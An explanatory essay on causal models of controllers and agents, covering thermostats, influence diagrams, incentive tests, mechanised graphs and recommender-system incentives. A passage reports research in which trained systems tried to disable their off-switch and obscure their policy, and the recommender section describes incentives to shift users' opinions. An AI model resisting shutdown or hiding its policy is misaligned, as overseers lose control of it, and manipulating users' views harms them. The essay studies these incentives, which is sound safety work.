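We can easily set the output by disconnecting the thermostat and fixing the heater at some level, do(O = o). The room temperature then becomes o + D and follows the weather perfectly. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) argues for relying on interventions like this, which fix a variable outright, ahead of tests for independence, because many natural systems have stabilising pathways that keep such tests from detecting causal links.

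Setting the perception works less well. Suppose somebody holds the room at a value p below the reference R, whatever the heater does. We delete the equation for P and keep the one for O, which becomes dO/dt = k(R − p). The right-hand side is a positive constant, so O grows at a steady rate forever. With k = 100 and the room held 1 degree too cold, O rises by 100 every second and passes 6,000 within a minute. A real heater would reach its maximum and stay there. The equilibrium model also fails, because at rest the controller's equation requires P = R, which contradicts P = p. If p equals R, the output stays wherever it was, so every value of O is a solution.

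Kennaway points out that a weaker intervention on P is just another disturbance. A candle next to a thermostat doesn't warm the thermostat for long, because the furnace cuts back until the reading is normal again, and the rest of the room gets colder. An investigator who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a way the furnace detects candles. But when a disturbance ought to change a variable and doesn't, and something else changes to oppose the disturbance, a controller is a likely explanation.

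### Loops, time scales and equilibrium

Kennaway concludes that no method of causal analysis that requires faithfulness is applicable to control systems. In the first simulation, with exact measurements and enough data, the only independence among the three varying signals is between O and P. An algorithm that assumes no loops and no hidden common causes would then return O → D ← P, the one graph that implies this independence and no other. If the disturbance D is the weather, this graph means that the heater and the room temperature cause the weather. The investigator could not detect the error from the data, because the data fit the wrong graph perfectly. Weaker forms of faithfulness also fail. Kennaway tested one on the version with a moving dial, and half of the twelve correlations that it requires to be non-zero were zero.

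In *Robustness and Modularity*, Boone blames a different assumption, the ban on loops. Boone is replying to the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who argued that when a biological system keeps working despite damage, its mechanisms cannot be changed independently of one another. One of Boone's counterexamples is a type of nerve cell that fires in bursts. When experimenters partly blocked the sodium current that sustains the bursts, the opposing potassium current also fell, and the cell kept firing. The potassium current fell because the block had changed the cell's electrical signal, so this was an ordinary downstream effect and no other mechanism had to change.

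This is a good defence of independent mechanisms, and it also applies to the thermostat, where we can change the insulation without changing the rule that runs the heater. But allowing loops does not restore faithfulness, because O and P are neighbours in the loop, and faithfulness for cyclic graphs also requires neighbours to be dependent. Boone's remark about limits is more useful here. The nerve cell tolerates the loss of up to about half of its sodium current, but losing more disrupts the bursts. Similarly, a room gets cold on days when the heater is already at full power, so records that include such days show that the weather affects the room.

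Weinberger answers the general problem, though without discussing Kennaway's paper, using the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. As the engine speeds up, a spinning pair of weighted arms swings outwards and partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine again. If we draw a separate node for every moment, a chain of arrows leads from a brief extra load at time 0 to the engine's speed at time 100. But the load and the speed are uncorrelated, because the governor has restored the speed by then. This violates faithfulness, but only in a graph that follows a fast process over a long period. Models of the first few moments and of the settled engine are both sound. Weinberger sees an advantage in such failures, because if every brief disturbance left a lasting trace, everything would depend on everything else, and we could hardly say what causes what on a larger scale.

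The governor is a weaker controller than Kennaway's, since a permanent change in load does change the engine's final speed. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) formally analyses systems that recover fully from such changes. A variable perfectly adapts to an input if it responds at first to a lasting change in the input and then returns to its original value. Systems that are not controllers can also do this. For example, if a bath's drain is widened while the tap is running, the outflow rises, then falls as the water level drops, until it again equals the inflow. Blom and Mooij draw one graph from the equations of change and another from the equations at equilibrium. Under some technical conditions, a variable perfectly adapts to an input if a path of arrows connects them in the first graph but not in the second.

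Kennaway's controller passes this test. Over time, D affects P directly. At equilibrium, the controller's equation reduces to P = R, which settles P without any reference to D, and the other equation then gives O = P − D. The equilibrium graph is R → P → O ← D. It implies that P and D are independent, as they nearly were in the simulation with the moving dial, so this independence is no longer a violation of faithfulness. (P and R are still almost identical, which breaks faithfulness in another way, but an investigator would notice that.)

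Kennaway's conclusion therefore holds for discovering the loop between O and P from records of a settled system. It is too strong as a claim about all causal knowledge of such systems, because the equilibrium graph correctly predicts the effects of a lasting change in the dial or the weather. But if somebody holds the room at the wrong temperature, the output grows without limit, whereas the arrow P → O implies that it would settle at a new level. Blom and Mooij avoid this mistake by using separate graphs for independences and for the effects of interventions. These arguments assume that the investigator knows the system has settled and has some idea of its equations, while Kennaway was mainly worried about controllers that nobody has noticed yet.

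Blom and Mooij suspect that cells contain perfectly adapting systems. In a widely used set of protein measurements, the accepted chain of influence was RAF → MEK → ERK, so a drug that stops MEK from acting on ERK should change only ERK. But in the data, the levels of active RAF and MEK rise. A model with feedback from ERK and perfect adaptation predicts those rises. It explains four of the five observations that Blom and Mooij list, while the simple chain explains two. Neither model explains why MEK and ERK are uncorrelated. When Blom and Mooij ran a simple discovery algorithm on data simulated from the adaptive model, it identified MEK as a cause of RAF, the reverse of the accepted direction. The algorithm's tests did not yield that pattern on the real measurements, and Blom and Mooij do not claim that their model of the cell is realistic.

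## How are choices and goals added to a causal graph?

A thermostat follows the same rule whatever fuel costs, but a tenant who runs the heater by hand may change rules from one winter to the next, because the tenant chooses a rule for the results it brings. To represent the tenant's choice in a causal graph, we have to leave the heater's equation unspecified and add the tenant's goal.

Decision analysts had diagrams that included choices and goals before Pearl developed the modern theory of causal graphs. In 1981, Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the influence diagram, which has nodes for chance events, nodes for decisions and usually a node for utility, a number that measures how well things turn out for the decision maker. Analysts used these diagrams to help clients choose, and the arrows did not have to be causal for that purpose.

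### Arrows that predict and arrows that cause

Heckerman and Shachter (1995) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that an arrow from a variable into a decision node means the decision maker will know that variable when choosing. An arrow from a variable into a chance node means only that the first helps to predict the second. Suppose you bet on a fair coin. You win half the time whether you bet on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though your bet affects whether you win on each toss.

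An arrow can also appear from one variable to another that it doesn't directly affect. For example, a doctor's recommendation affects a patient's recovery only through whether the patient takes the recommended treatment. But a gene may influence how patients respond to both the advice and the treatment. Taking the treatment is then a collider, because the recommendation and the gene both have arrows into it. Among patients who take the treatment, the recommendation is correlated with the gene, and therefore with recovery. If the diagram leaves out the gene, the analyst has to draw an arrow from the recommendation to recovery.

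Neither flaw matters to someone who only wants to choose well, because the diagram still gives the right probabilities for each option. They matter for counterfactuals, though. If you bet on heads and lost, you would certainly have won by betting on tails, but a diagram without the coin can only give that a probability of one half.

Heckerman and Shachter address this problem by defining cause in terms of decisions. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's idea of a state of the world, which determines what would follow from each available act. A variable responds to a decision if its value depends on what the decision maker does in at least one possible state of the world. The causes of a variable are a smallest set of other variables such that any change of decision that would leave the whole set unchanged would also leave the variable unchanged. Taking the treatment is therefore a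 cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The words "with respect to" are essential because causal claims can vary with the decisions available. For example, someone might believe that a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to an imagined change of chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to an operation at birth.

The definition also addresses a gap in Pearl's account, which assumes that we can recognise an intervention on a single variable. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy, so we give them a large sum of stolen money and tell them where it came from. For most people this would affect happiness directly as well as through wealth, so it is not an intervention on wealth alone, but we need some causal knowledge to see that. Heckerman and Shachter replace this knowledge with judgements about what would differ under different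 acts. These judgements are counterfactual, so the definition mostly replaces one assumption with another, although Heckerman and Shachter report that decision makers are comfortable making such judgements.

Heckerman and Shachter put all the uncertainty about how a variable reacts into a separate node. If a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, for example, this node records whether the patient follows the advice, does the opposite, always takes the treatment or never takes it. The node and the recommendation together determine whether the patient takes the treatment. Heckerman and Shachter call this type of diagram canonical. They show that canonical diagrams and Pearl's structural models can each represent the other, with the reaction nodes serving as background factors.

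Canonical form still allows some arrows to point the wrong way. Suppose air pressure moves the needle of a barometer, and you look at the needle before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Reversing the arrow between pressure and needle leaves every probability and the best decision unchanged. Canonical form permits the reversal because neither variable responds to your decision. But only the correct arrow implies that a change in pressure would change what you do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract example with this structure and therefore requires every arrow to be causal. It calls the result a causal influence diagram, a name that Heckerman and Shachter had used for a weaker condition in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994).

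### An equation left blank

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed an early version of the formal model behind these diagrams in 2002. Chance nodes and utility nodes have equations and background factors, as in any structural causal model. A decision node has no equation until an agent selects one. Everitt and colleagues made this precise under the name "structural causal influence model". Their graphs contain no loops, and no arrows leave a utility node. If there are several utility nodes, the agent tries to maximize their expected sum.

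An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when choosing, though the agent is free to ignore that information. We can add or delete such an arrow without rewriting any equation, because a decision node has no equation.

The agent's decision rule is a function from these observations, and possibly a private random factor, to a choice. If there is only one decision, this rule is the whole policy. Filling in the blank with the rule gives back an ordinary structural causal model. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) take a textbook graph of rain, a sprinkler and a lawn, delete the probabilities that govern the sprinkler, and let an agent choose them.

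We can do the same to the house. The weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and the room is warm if the weather is mild or the heater is on. The tenant sees the weather before deciding whether to turn on the heater. Utility is 1 if the room is warm and 0 otherwise, with 0.2 subtracted if the heater is on.

| Decision rule | Room warm | Heater on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| never on | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
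| always on | 100% | 100% | 0.8 |
| on when cold | 100% | 50% | 0.9 |
| on when mild | 50% | 50% | 0.4 |
| on when cold, but wrong one day in ten | 95% | 50% | 0.85 |

Each row is a different structural causal model of the same house, and the last is the house with the outdoor sensor that sometimes misfires. This addresses one of Compagno and Zennaro's complaints about the dated graph, that it treats a single way of acting as part of the house. The best rule also depends on the utility. If running the heater lowered the utility by 1.2 instead of 0.2, "on when cold" would score only 0.4 and the tenant would do better to leave the heater off, but the equations for the weather and the room would stay the same.

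### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* contains a smaller example with no observations. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is choice → position → utility.

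The mouse can succeed by going where it intended and finding cheese there, or by slipping towards cheese on the other side:

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The best policy is to go right. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead, the two results swap, and the best policy is to go left. In general, if the mouse goes where it intends with probability p and the cheese is on the right with probability q, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The mouse should therefore also go left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice usually sends it the wrong way.

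If the policy "go right" is already written into the model, moving the cheese lowers the mouse's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.30. If we solve the diagram again after the move, the chance stays at 0.70 because the mouse now goes left. Which answer is correct depends on whether the mouse can find out about the change before it settles on a policy. The diagram has no arrow to show this, so mechanised graphs add one.

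### Four things to read from the arrows

Decision analysts use influence diagrams to find a good policy. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave after training for some objective. Often they don't need the equations to do this. They define four properties that a variable can have in relation to an agent, and prove that each can be tested using only the graph.

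| Property of variable X | Test on the graph |
|---|---|
| Value of information | After we add an arrow from X to the decision, the decision and the agent's other observations do not d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of the decision. |
| Response incentive | After we delete the arrows from observations that fail the test above, a path of arrows leads from X to the decision. |
| Value of control | After the same deletion, a path of arrows leads from X to a utility node. |
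| Instrumental control incentive | A path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. |

These are easiest to understand if we give the cheese's location its own node, with an arrow to utility. The cheese is again on the right with probability 0.9.

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by seeing it before choosing. A mouse that can see the cheese heads towards it and arrives with probability 0.75. Seeing the cheese raises the mouse's expected utility by 0.05. The definition excludes variables that the decision influences, because an arrow from them back to the decision would create a loop.

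There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would choose differently after some change to it. The mouse gains this incentive only once it can see the cheese, because until then nothing that happens to the cheese can affect its decision.

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing that variable's equation. A mouse that could choose its position without slipping would always go right and succeed with probability 0.90, so control of its position is worth 0.20. Control of the cheese is worth only 0.05, because a mouse that could place the cheese on the right could still slip on the ice.

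An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can use that variable as a means, so that under every optimal policy, changing its choice would alter expected utility by way of the variable. Suppose the mouse makes its best choice, going right, but its position alone responds as though it had chosen left. Its chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position but none on the cheese, which its choice can't move. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an early version of this work, restricts the incentive to what the agent can influence because an incentive should help to predict behaviour.

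The tests are more useful when the answer is less obvious. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and scores it on accuracy. Race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences the applicant's education and later grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the test for value of information removes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from school. A path of arrows then runs from race through school to the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model. Where this incentive is present, every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning it would make a different prediction for some applicants if their race had been different.

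If the designers hide the school from the model, the response incentive disappears, but an applicant's race gains value of information. Race would add nothing for a model that sees the school, while an optimal model that can't see the school would use race if it somehow gained access to it. A designer who checked only one of these properties could therefore miss a problem.

The grades have value of control, since a predictor that could choose them would never be wrong. But this graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them, because the prediction doesn't influence the grade. If teachers saw the predictions and treated students accordingly, we would have to add an arrow from prediction to grade, and the graph would then admit the incentive. By the same test, the graph of a recommender system rewarded for clicks admits an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

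### What the tests can and cannot show

Everitt and colleagues prove that the tests are sound and complete. If a graph fails a test, no model with that graph has the property, and if it passes, at least one does. They therefore write that a graph "admits" an incentive, which a particular model with that graph may lack. For example, suppose the ice is so slippery that the mouse goes where it intends only half the time. The graph is the same and still admits an instrumental control incentive on position, but the mouse has no such incentive because it succeeds half the time whatever it chooses. Likewise, if the cheese is always on the right, seeing it doesn't help the mouse.

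A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they depend on the arrows being right. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the arrows because they built the system and chose its objective. Designers are less likely to know the arrows in the parts of the graph that describe users or schools. The proofs cover only a single decision. For a series of decisions, the modeller can fill in policies for the later ones and analyse the first.

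A correct statement about optimal policies may not describe a particular agent. A badly trained grade predictor might use gender even though it has no incentive to. An optimal policy may also affect a variable only as a side effect, and the instrumental control incentive is defined to exclude such effects. A designer worried about harm to users would want to know about both kinds of behavior.

The training method can matter as well. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarises research on learning systems whose users sometimes interrupt them or override their actions. Some training methods try out whole policies and keep those that score well, so they exploit every causal path in the environment. In small simulated worlds, systems trained this way tried to disable their off-switch and to obscure their policy. Systems trained with Q-learning did neither.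 Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the system will take the best available action at the next step, so it leaves out the possibility that a user will override that next action. In effect, it treats the arrow from the user's interventions to the system's later actions as missing. We could not have predicted this difference in behaviour from the graph of the environment alone.

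### Separating what a variable does from what others receive

In an influence diagram, the agent's reasoning takes place outside the equations, where somebody works out the best policy and then writes it in. *Settable Systems*, by the economists White and Chalak (2009), puts the optimisation into the model. They argue that Pearl's framework handles optimisation and equilibrium badly because the framework requires the equations to have exactly one solution for every value of the background factors.

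Their main example is a program that predicts Y from X with a straight line, α + βX, and tries to make the average squared error as small as possible. Some learning methods hold one of the two numbers fixed while they adjust the other. Let μX and μY be the averages of X and Y, and let μXX and μXY be the averages of X² and XY. The best value of each number, given the other, is

α = μY − βμX
β = (μXY − αμX)/μXX.

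These equations form a loop like that of the two shops, and the product of the two influences is μX²/μXX. This product is below 1 as long as X varies. If X is always 2 and Y averages 10, the product is exactly 1, and both equations reduce to α + 2β = 10, which has infinitely many solutions. Pearl's definition excludes such a model, even though there is a single best α for any given β.

White and Chalak avoid the problem by splitting each variable into a response, which is the value the optimisation gives it, and a setting, which is the value the other variables receive. The first equation now gives the response of α to a setting of β, the second gives the response of β to a setting of α, and a variable's response doesn't have to equal its setting. The modeller also states which variables respond together. If the program adjusts α and β separately, each can cause the other. If it adjusts them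 jointly, both depend only on the averages, and neither causes the other. When several values are equally good, an extra rule picks one, for example β = 0 when X never varies. The same method gives each player in a game a definite best reply, even if the game has no equilibrium or more than one.

This is a fair objection to the definition White and Chalak were considering. It is weaker against the cyclic models of Bongers and colleagues, which can have no solution or many. The loop is also avoidable. If we hold β fixed, we can draw an ordinary graph with an arrow from β to α, and if we hold α fixed, we can draw another with an arrow from α to β. The loop appears only when we overlay the two graphs, and White and Chalak call it an artefact of doing so.

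Settable systems are still a careful way to record which variables adjust to which. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) treats them as perhaps the closest relative of causal games, but better suited to the details of a learning process than to the relations between players' decisions. Their drawback for our purposes is that no variable represents the system's goal. White and Chalak class the criterion that a system optimises, such as squared error, as a fixed attribute, which cannot be a cause in their framework. To ask how the program would behave with a different goal, we therefore have to compare two systems.

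### Decisions that continue through time

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends influence diagrams to let earlier variables limit the choices available in a decision. For example, a consumer can't spend more than they have in the bank. It also allows open nodes, which have neither an equation nor probabilities, where the modeller can attach another model.

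One of their examples is a consumer who lives for two periods. To add numbers, suppose the consumer has 90 to spend, with no interest or further income, and that utility is ln(c1) + 0.8 ln(c2), where c1 and c2 are the amounts spent in each period. In the second period, the consumer should spend whatever is left, so we can choose c1 to maximise ln(c1) + 0.8 ln(90 − c1), which gives 50 in the first period and 40 in the second. The problem splits in two because the first period affects the second only through savings. If people get used to what they spend, so that 40 is less enjoyable after spending 50, the link between the periods must include both savings and past spending.

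The general condition for splitting a problem this way is that the decisions and observations in the later part d-separate the linking variables from that part's utilities. We can then solve the later part once for each value of the link. With 100 possible policies in each part and 10 values of the link, this leaves about 1,100 cases to check instead of 10,000.

A structural causal decision process repeats a model of this kind from period to period. The modeller specifies which variables at the end of one period set the open nodes at the start of the next, and which variable is the discount factor. This is a compact way to write the dated graph that the sceptic prefers, with decisions included. Because the discount factor is a variable, the consumer can become more or less patient over time.

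The treatment of memory is the most distinctive part. Benthall and Lujan's agents remember only what the graph passes on to them. In the usual model for an agent that sees only part of its situation, the partially observable Markov decision process, analysts normally assume that the agent keeps track of everything its past observations imply. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer sees the total amount available but can't tell whether a rise in income is permanent. Without a memory node, the consumer judges from the current total alone. With a memory that holds only a 0 or a 1, the consumer chooses one rule for spending and another for what to store. In a further version, the consumer also chooses how noisy the memory is and loses 1/r in utility for noise of size r, so the loss is larger for a more accurate memory.

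Benthall and Lujan state that a partially observable Markov decision process cannot represent this last version. A modeller could limit memory in such a process by ruling out policies that need more, but this would impose the limit from outside, and the agent would not weigh it against other considerations. The framework so far covers only a single agent, and they leave fitting the models to data for later work.

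### Who decides what counts as a decision?

All of these models start with the decisions already marked. This causes little trouble in decision analysis, where the clients know which choices are theirs. It is a bigger assumption when we want to predict a system we did not build or do not fully understand. *Discovering Agents* notes that modellers often assume the graph without much justification. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues include a clearer meaning for decision and utility nodes in their list of future work.

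Data alone can't settle whether a variable should be modelled as a decision. For the house with the outdoor sensor, we can give the heater a fixed equation with some random error, or make it the decision of a tenant who likes a warm room, dislikes paying for heat and sometimes makes mistakes. Both models imply exactly the same hundred days of records, but only the model with the tenant has incentives to analyse.

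White and Chalak name a governing principle, such as optimisation, and let it determine which variables respond. But they count any system that maximises or minimises something, including physical systems that settle where their energy is lowest, so a hanging chain would qualify on the same terms as the tenant.

The two models of the heater make different predictions about what would happen if its effects changed. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the sensor would keep switching it on in cold weather, while a tenant would soon stop. To tell the models apart, we would have to change what the heater does and give its controller time to adapt.

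## How can an outcome explain the action that comes before it?

A tenant turns on the heater because it will warm the room, but the room warms after the heater is on. In a similar example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler because water makes the grass green. He probably wouldn't bother if the grass didn't need water. The green grass seems to explain the watering, but it comes days later, and an ordinary causal graph has an arrow only from the sprinkler to the grass.

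In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes "agency is time travel" as a short definition. An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses on that basis. So in one sense the consequence causes the action, even though the action comes first.

The obvious reply is that an outcome can't cause an earlier action. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees on a freezing day and leaves a window open. The heater comes on, but the room never reaches 20. With the window closed, the heater would still have come on, and the room would have reached 20. The later temperature differs between the two cases, so it can't be what turned the heater on. The dial setting and the current reading explain that. Mr Jones, unlike a thermostat, can forecast an outcome, but he makes his forecast before he acts. If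 pests have killed the lawn's roots without his knowing, he will water it anyway and it will stay brown.

Garrabrant's own solution is close to this reply. An abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the physical consequences. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he says that apparent loops come from confusing a variable with an abstract copy of it. Filan's example is a Go player whose expectation leads to a move that changes the board. If we think of the expectation as a simplified copy of what happens on the board, there also seems to be an arrow from the board back to the expectation.

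Garrabrant doubts that ordinary causal graphs can express this solution. A simplified copy is a function of the original, so the usual convention would draw the arrow from the original to the copy, but the solution needs the arrow to point the other way. Garrabrant therefore gave up arrows and developed a different theory of time. But a forecast doesn't have to be a function of the outcome it describes, and as Filan points out, guesses can be wrong. Mr Jones bases his forecast on earlier summers, when grass responded to water the same way it does this summer. How grass responds to water is already a fact before he touches the sprinkler, and mechanised graphs give that fact its own node.

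### Adding mechanisms to the mouse

The graph for the mouse on the ice was choice → position → utility. The mouse goes where it intends with probability p = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. *Discovering Agents* turns this graph into a mechanised graph, which we can build in three steps.

1. Add a mechanism node for each variable. The choice gets the mouse's decision rule, the position gets p, and the utility gets q, because q determines how likely the mouse is to find cheese in each square.
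2. Draw an arrow from each mechanism node to its own variable.
3. Draw an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first can change the second while all the other mechanisms stay fixed.

As we saw earlier, the mouse's best rule can change if someone moves the cheese or alters the ice. If the mouse has time to find out, its decision rule changes too, so arrows run to the rule from the mechanisms of both utility and position. No arrows point into p or q, because the ice and the cheese do not respond to the mouse's habits. The finished graph has seven arrows:

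p → decision rule ← q
decision rule → choice → position → utility
p → position
q → utility

This graph has no loop, because every path of arrows ends at utility and no arrow leaves it. The mouse's choice depends on how going left or right affects its chance of getting cheese, not on whether it actually gets any. A mouse that goes right finds no cheese on 30 per cent of runs, and we would explain its choice the same way on those runs as on the others.

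MacDermott and colleagues describe the sprinkler as a case of "feedback loop, or backwards causality", but their graph contains neither. They explain in a footnote that no arrow runs from the grass itself to the watering policy. *Discovering Agents* notes that the arrows between mechanisms run against the order of events, since the position comes after the choice but the position's mechanism points to the decision rule. Only the direction of the arrows is reversed, because p and q are already fixed when the mouse settles on a rule.

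The graph also distinguishes two kinds of experiment. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable responds to its parents, early enough for the agent to adapt. An object-level intervention changes a variable's value after the agent has fixed its decision rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* calls these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square on a single run is an object-level intervention. It lowers the mouse's chance of finding cheese to 0.1 but doesn't change its decision rule.

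*Discovering Agents* makes this concrete by repeating the game many times. A mechanism intervention applies to every run, so the mouse can learn about it from earlier runs. An object-level intervention applies to a single run, after the mouse has finished learning. In order of time, earlier runs shape the mouse's rule, and the rule then determines its choice in the current run. Because p and q influence the earlier runs and the current run alike, the rule the mouse learned still suits the current run.

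### Which mechanisms matter to a decision?

In a larger graph, it would be tedious to work out the best rule for every possible mechanism. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published a test called s-reachability, which needs only the arrows. They used it to find which decision rules in a game matter to one another, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* extends it to the other mechanisms. To find out whether the mechanism of a variable V needs an arrow to the rule for a decision D:

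1. Give V an extra parent that has no other connections.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes when making that decision, as known.
3. Draw the arrow unless these known variables d-separate the extra parent from all of the agent's utility nodes downstream of D.

An agent choosing D needs to know how likely each level of utility is under each option, given what it observes. A mechanism that can't affect those probabilities can't affect which option is best. For the mouse, the path extra parent → position → utility connects the extra parent of position to utility. The mouse doesn't know its position when it chooses, so the path is open and we draw the arrow.

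The result changes if the mouse can see the cheese. The cheese's location is then a separate node, with arrows to both the choice and utility. Any path from the location's extra parent goes through the location, which the mouse now knows, so the path is blocked and we draw no arrow. This makes sense because a mouse that can see the cheese should head towards it, however often the cheese is on the right. The mouse still needs to adapt to the ice, and that arrow remains under the test.

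The value of q affects which rules maximise expected utility even when the mouse can see the cheese. If the cheese is never on the left, a rule that sends the mouse the wrong way whenever it sees cheese on the left does not lower its expected utility. S-reachability leaves out this effect because it assumes that agents choose sensibly even for observations that never occur. For agents that only maximise expected utility, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives a broader test that also adds an arrow from any mechanism that can change the probabilities of what the agent observes.

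Definitions of mechanised graphs also differ in whether they connect mechanism nodes to one another. Philip Dawid drew mechanism nodes in 2002 but did not connect them, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* calls a graph of this kind an "independent mechanised graph". Definitions also differ in how they handle ties, such as when p = 0.5 and going left and going right are equally good. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* allows either rule, while *Discovering Agents* assumes that the agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules.

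*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) removes the utility nodes and treats utility as a function of the other variables. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, their utility nodes would be related logically rather than causally, and a causal graph isn't meant to represent logical relations. Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that any variable maximises a constant utility. They therefore count an agent as non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This is a reasonable minimum for explaining an action by its outcome. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but, as *Discovering Agents* observes, it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

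*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) notes that loops can still appear among the mechanism nodes. A single forgetful person can create one. Suppose you hide a spare key in a drawer or a jar, and later have to look for it without remembering where you put it. The best place to look depends on your rule for hiding the key, and the best place to hide it depends on your rule for looking. Always using the drawer and always using the jar are both solutions, much as a loop between two shops' prices can have more than one. But this loop connects two decision rules, and no arrow runs from finding the key back to hiding it.

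### A recommender that predicts clicks

The extra nodes can reveal incentives that an ordinary influence diagram misses. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to shift users' opinions, for example towards extreme views that make their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead. In their diagram, the user's original opinion influences a model of that opinion, which the system sees when it recommends something. The recommendation influences the user's later opinion, but the predicted clicks depend only on the recommendation and the model of the original opinion. Since no arrow runs from the later opinion to the predicted clicks, the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the later opinion, and Everitt and colleagues considered the design safe in this respect.

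*Discovering Agents* reconsiders the case by examining where the predictions come from. In practice, engineers often fit them to data on past users. Suppose past users who saw balanced articles each clicked 5 times over the following week. Of those who saw extreme articles, half changed their views and clicked 12 times each, and the other half clicked 4 times each, for an average of 8. The system will therefore predict more clicks for extreme articles and recommend them. If extreme articles had not changed anybody's views, the average would have been 4, and the system would recommend balanced ones.

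The recommendations therefore depend on how people's opinions respond to them. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from that mechanism to the decision rule. The ordinary diagram is still correct, though incomplete. If today's user reads an extreme article and is unmoved, the prediction remains 8, so today's opinion doesn't influence today's reward. The diagram leaves out how past users' changes of opinion have already shaped the predictions.

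If the designers produced the predictions by a method that did not depend on how content changes people, the first of these arrows would disappear. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-wrote, suggests that such a method was probably intended in the original proposal. The two designs have the same ordinary diagram, so we can't tell from the diagram alone which one is safe.

*Discovering Agents* concludes that we can trust this kind of incentive analysis only when no arrows enter any mechanism other than a decision rule. This condition is demanding because many systems contain parts trained on people's behaviour. An ordinary graph could still represent the problem if the modeller added the past users, with arrows from their changed opinions to the predictions. The advantage of the mechanised graph is that it already has a node for how predictions work, so the modeller has to consider what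 influences it.

The extra nodes also clear up a confusion about systems whose actions users sometimes override. An earlier diagram had an arrow from the override to the system's policy, as though the system could observe each override before acting. In the mechanised version, the arrow starts at the override's mechanism. The system can adapt to how users generally override it without observing in advance whether they will override its next action.

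### Acting on what would have happened

Compagno and Zennaro take a different approach, which they call an intentional intervention. They make two copies of the same causal graph. One describes the house if nobody acts, and the other describes the house we observe, where an agent controls the heater. The copies have the same background factors, and therefore the same weather. In the observed copy, they replace the heater's usual equation with one that depends on the room temperature in the copy where nobody acts. The agent in their simulation turns the heater on if the room would otherwise have been cold, and off if it would have been warm.

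Here is the result for the house with the timer, where the weather and the timer are independent and each has two equally likely states.

| Weather | Heater if nobody acts | Room if nobody acts | Heater with the agent | Room with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | off | cold | on | warm |
| cold | on | warm | off | cold |
| mild | off | warm | off | warm |
| mild | on | warm | off | warm |

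Compagno and Zennaro prove that this construction never creates a loop, because arrows lead from the untouched copy to the observed copy and never back. It also explains why the weather and the heater are correlated when an agent is present. The agent has the heater on in half of the cold cases and none of the mild ones, because the untouched room temperature depends on the weather that both copies share. (An appendix lists the two as independent, but this is apparently a slip, since the simulated data in the same appendix show the dependence.)

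The second row of the table is odd. The room would have been warm because the timer was going to turn on the heater, so the agent turns the heater off and the room is cold. Overall, the room is cold exactly as often as it would have been without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro describe somebody who doesn't intervene when the room is already warm, but their definition always replaces the heater's equation with one that depends only on the untouched room temperature, so it can't represent leaving the heater as it was. Letting the new equation also depend on the untouched heater would easily fix this, and the room would then always be warm.

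The method assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge, meaning that it knows the true causal graph, and that it acts much faster than the background factors change. The second assumption justifies using the same weather in both copies. If the weather turned mild before the heater took effect, the agent would be responding to an outdated forecast.

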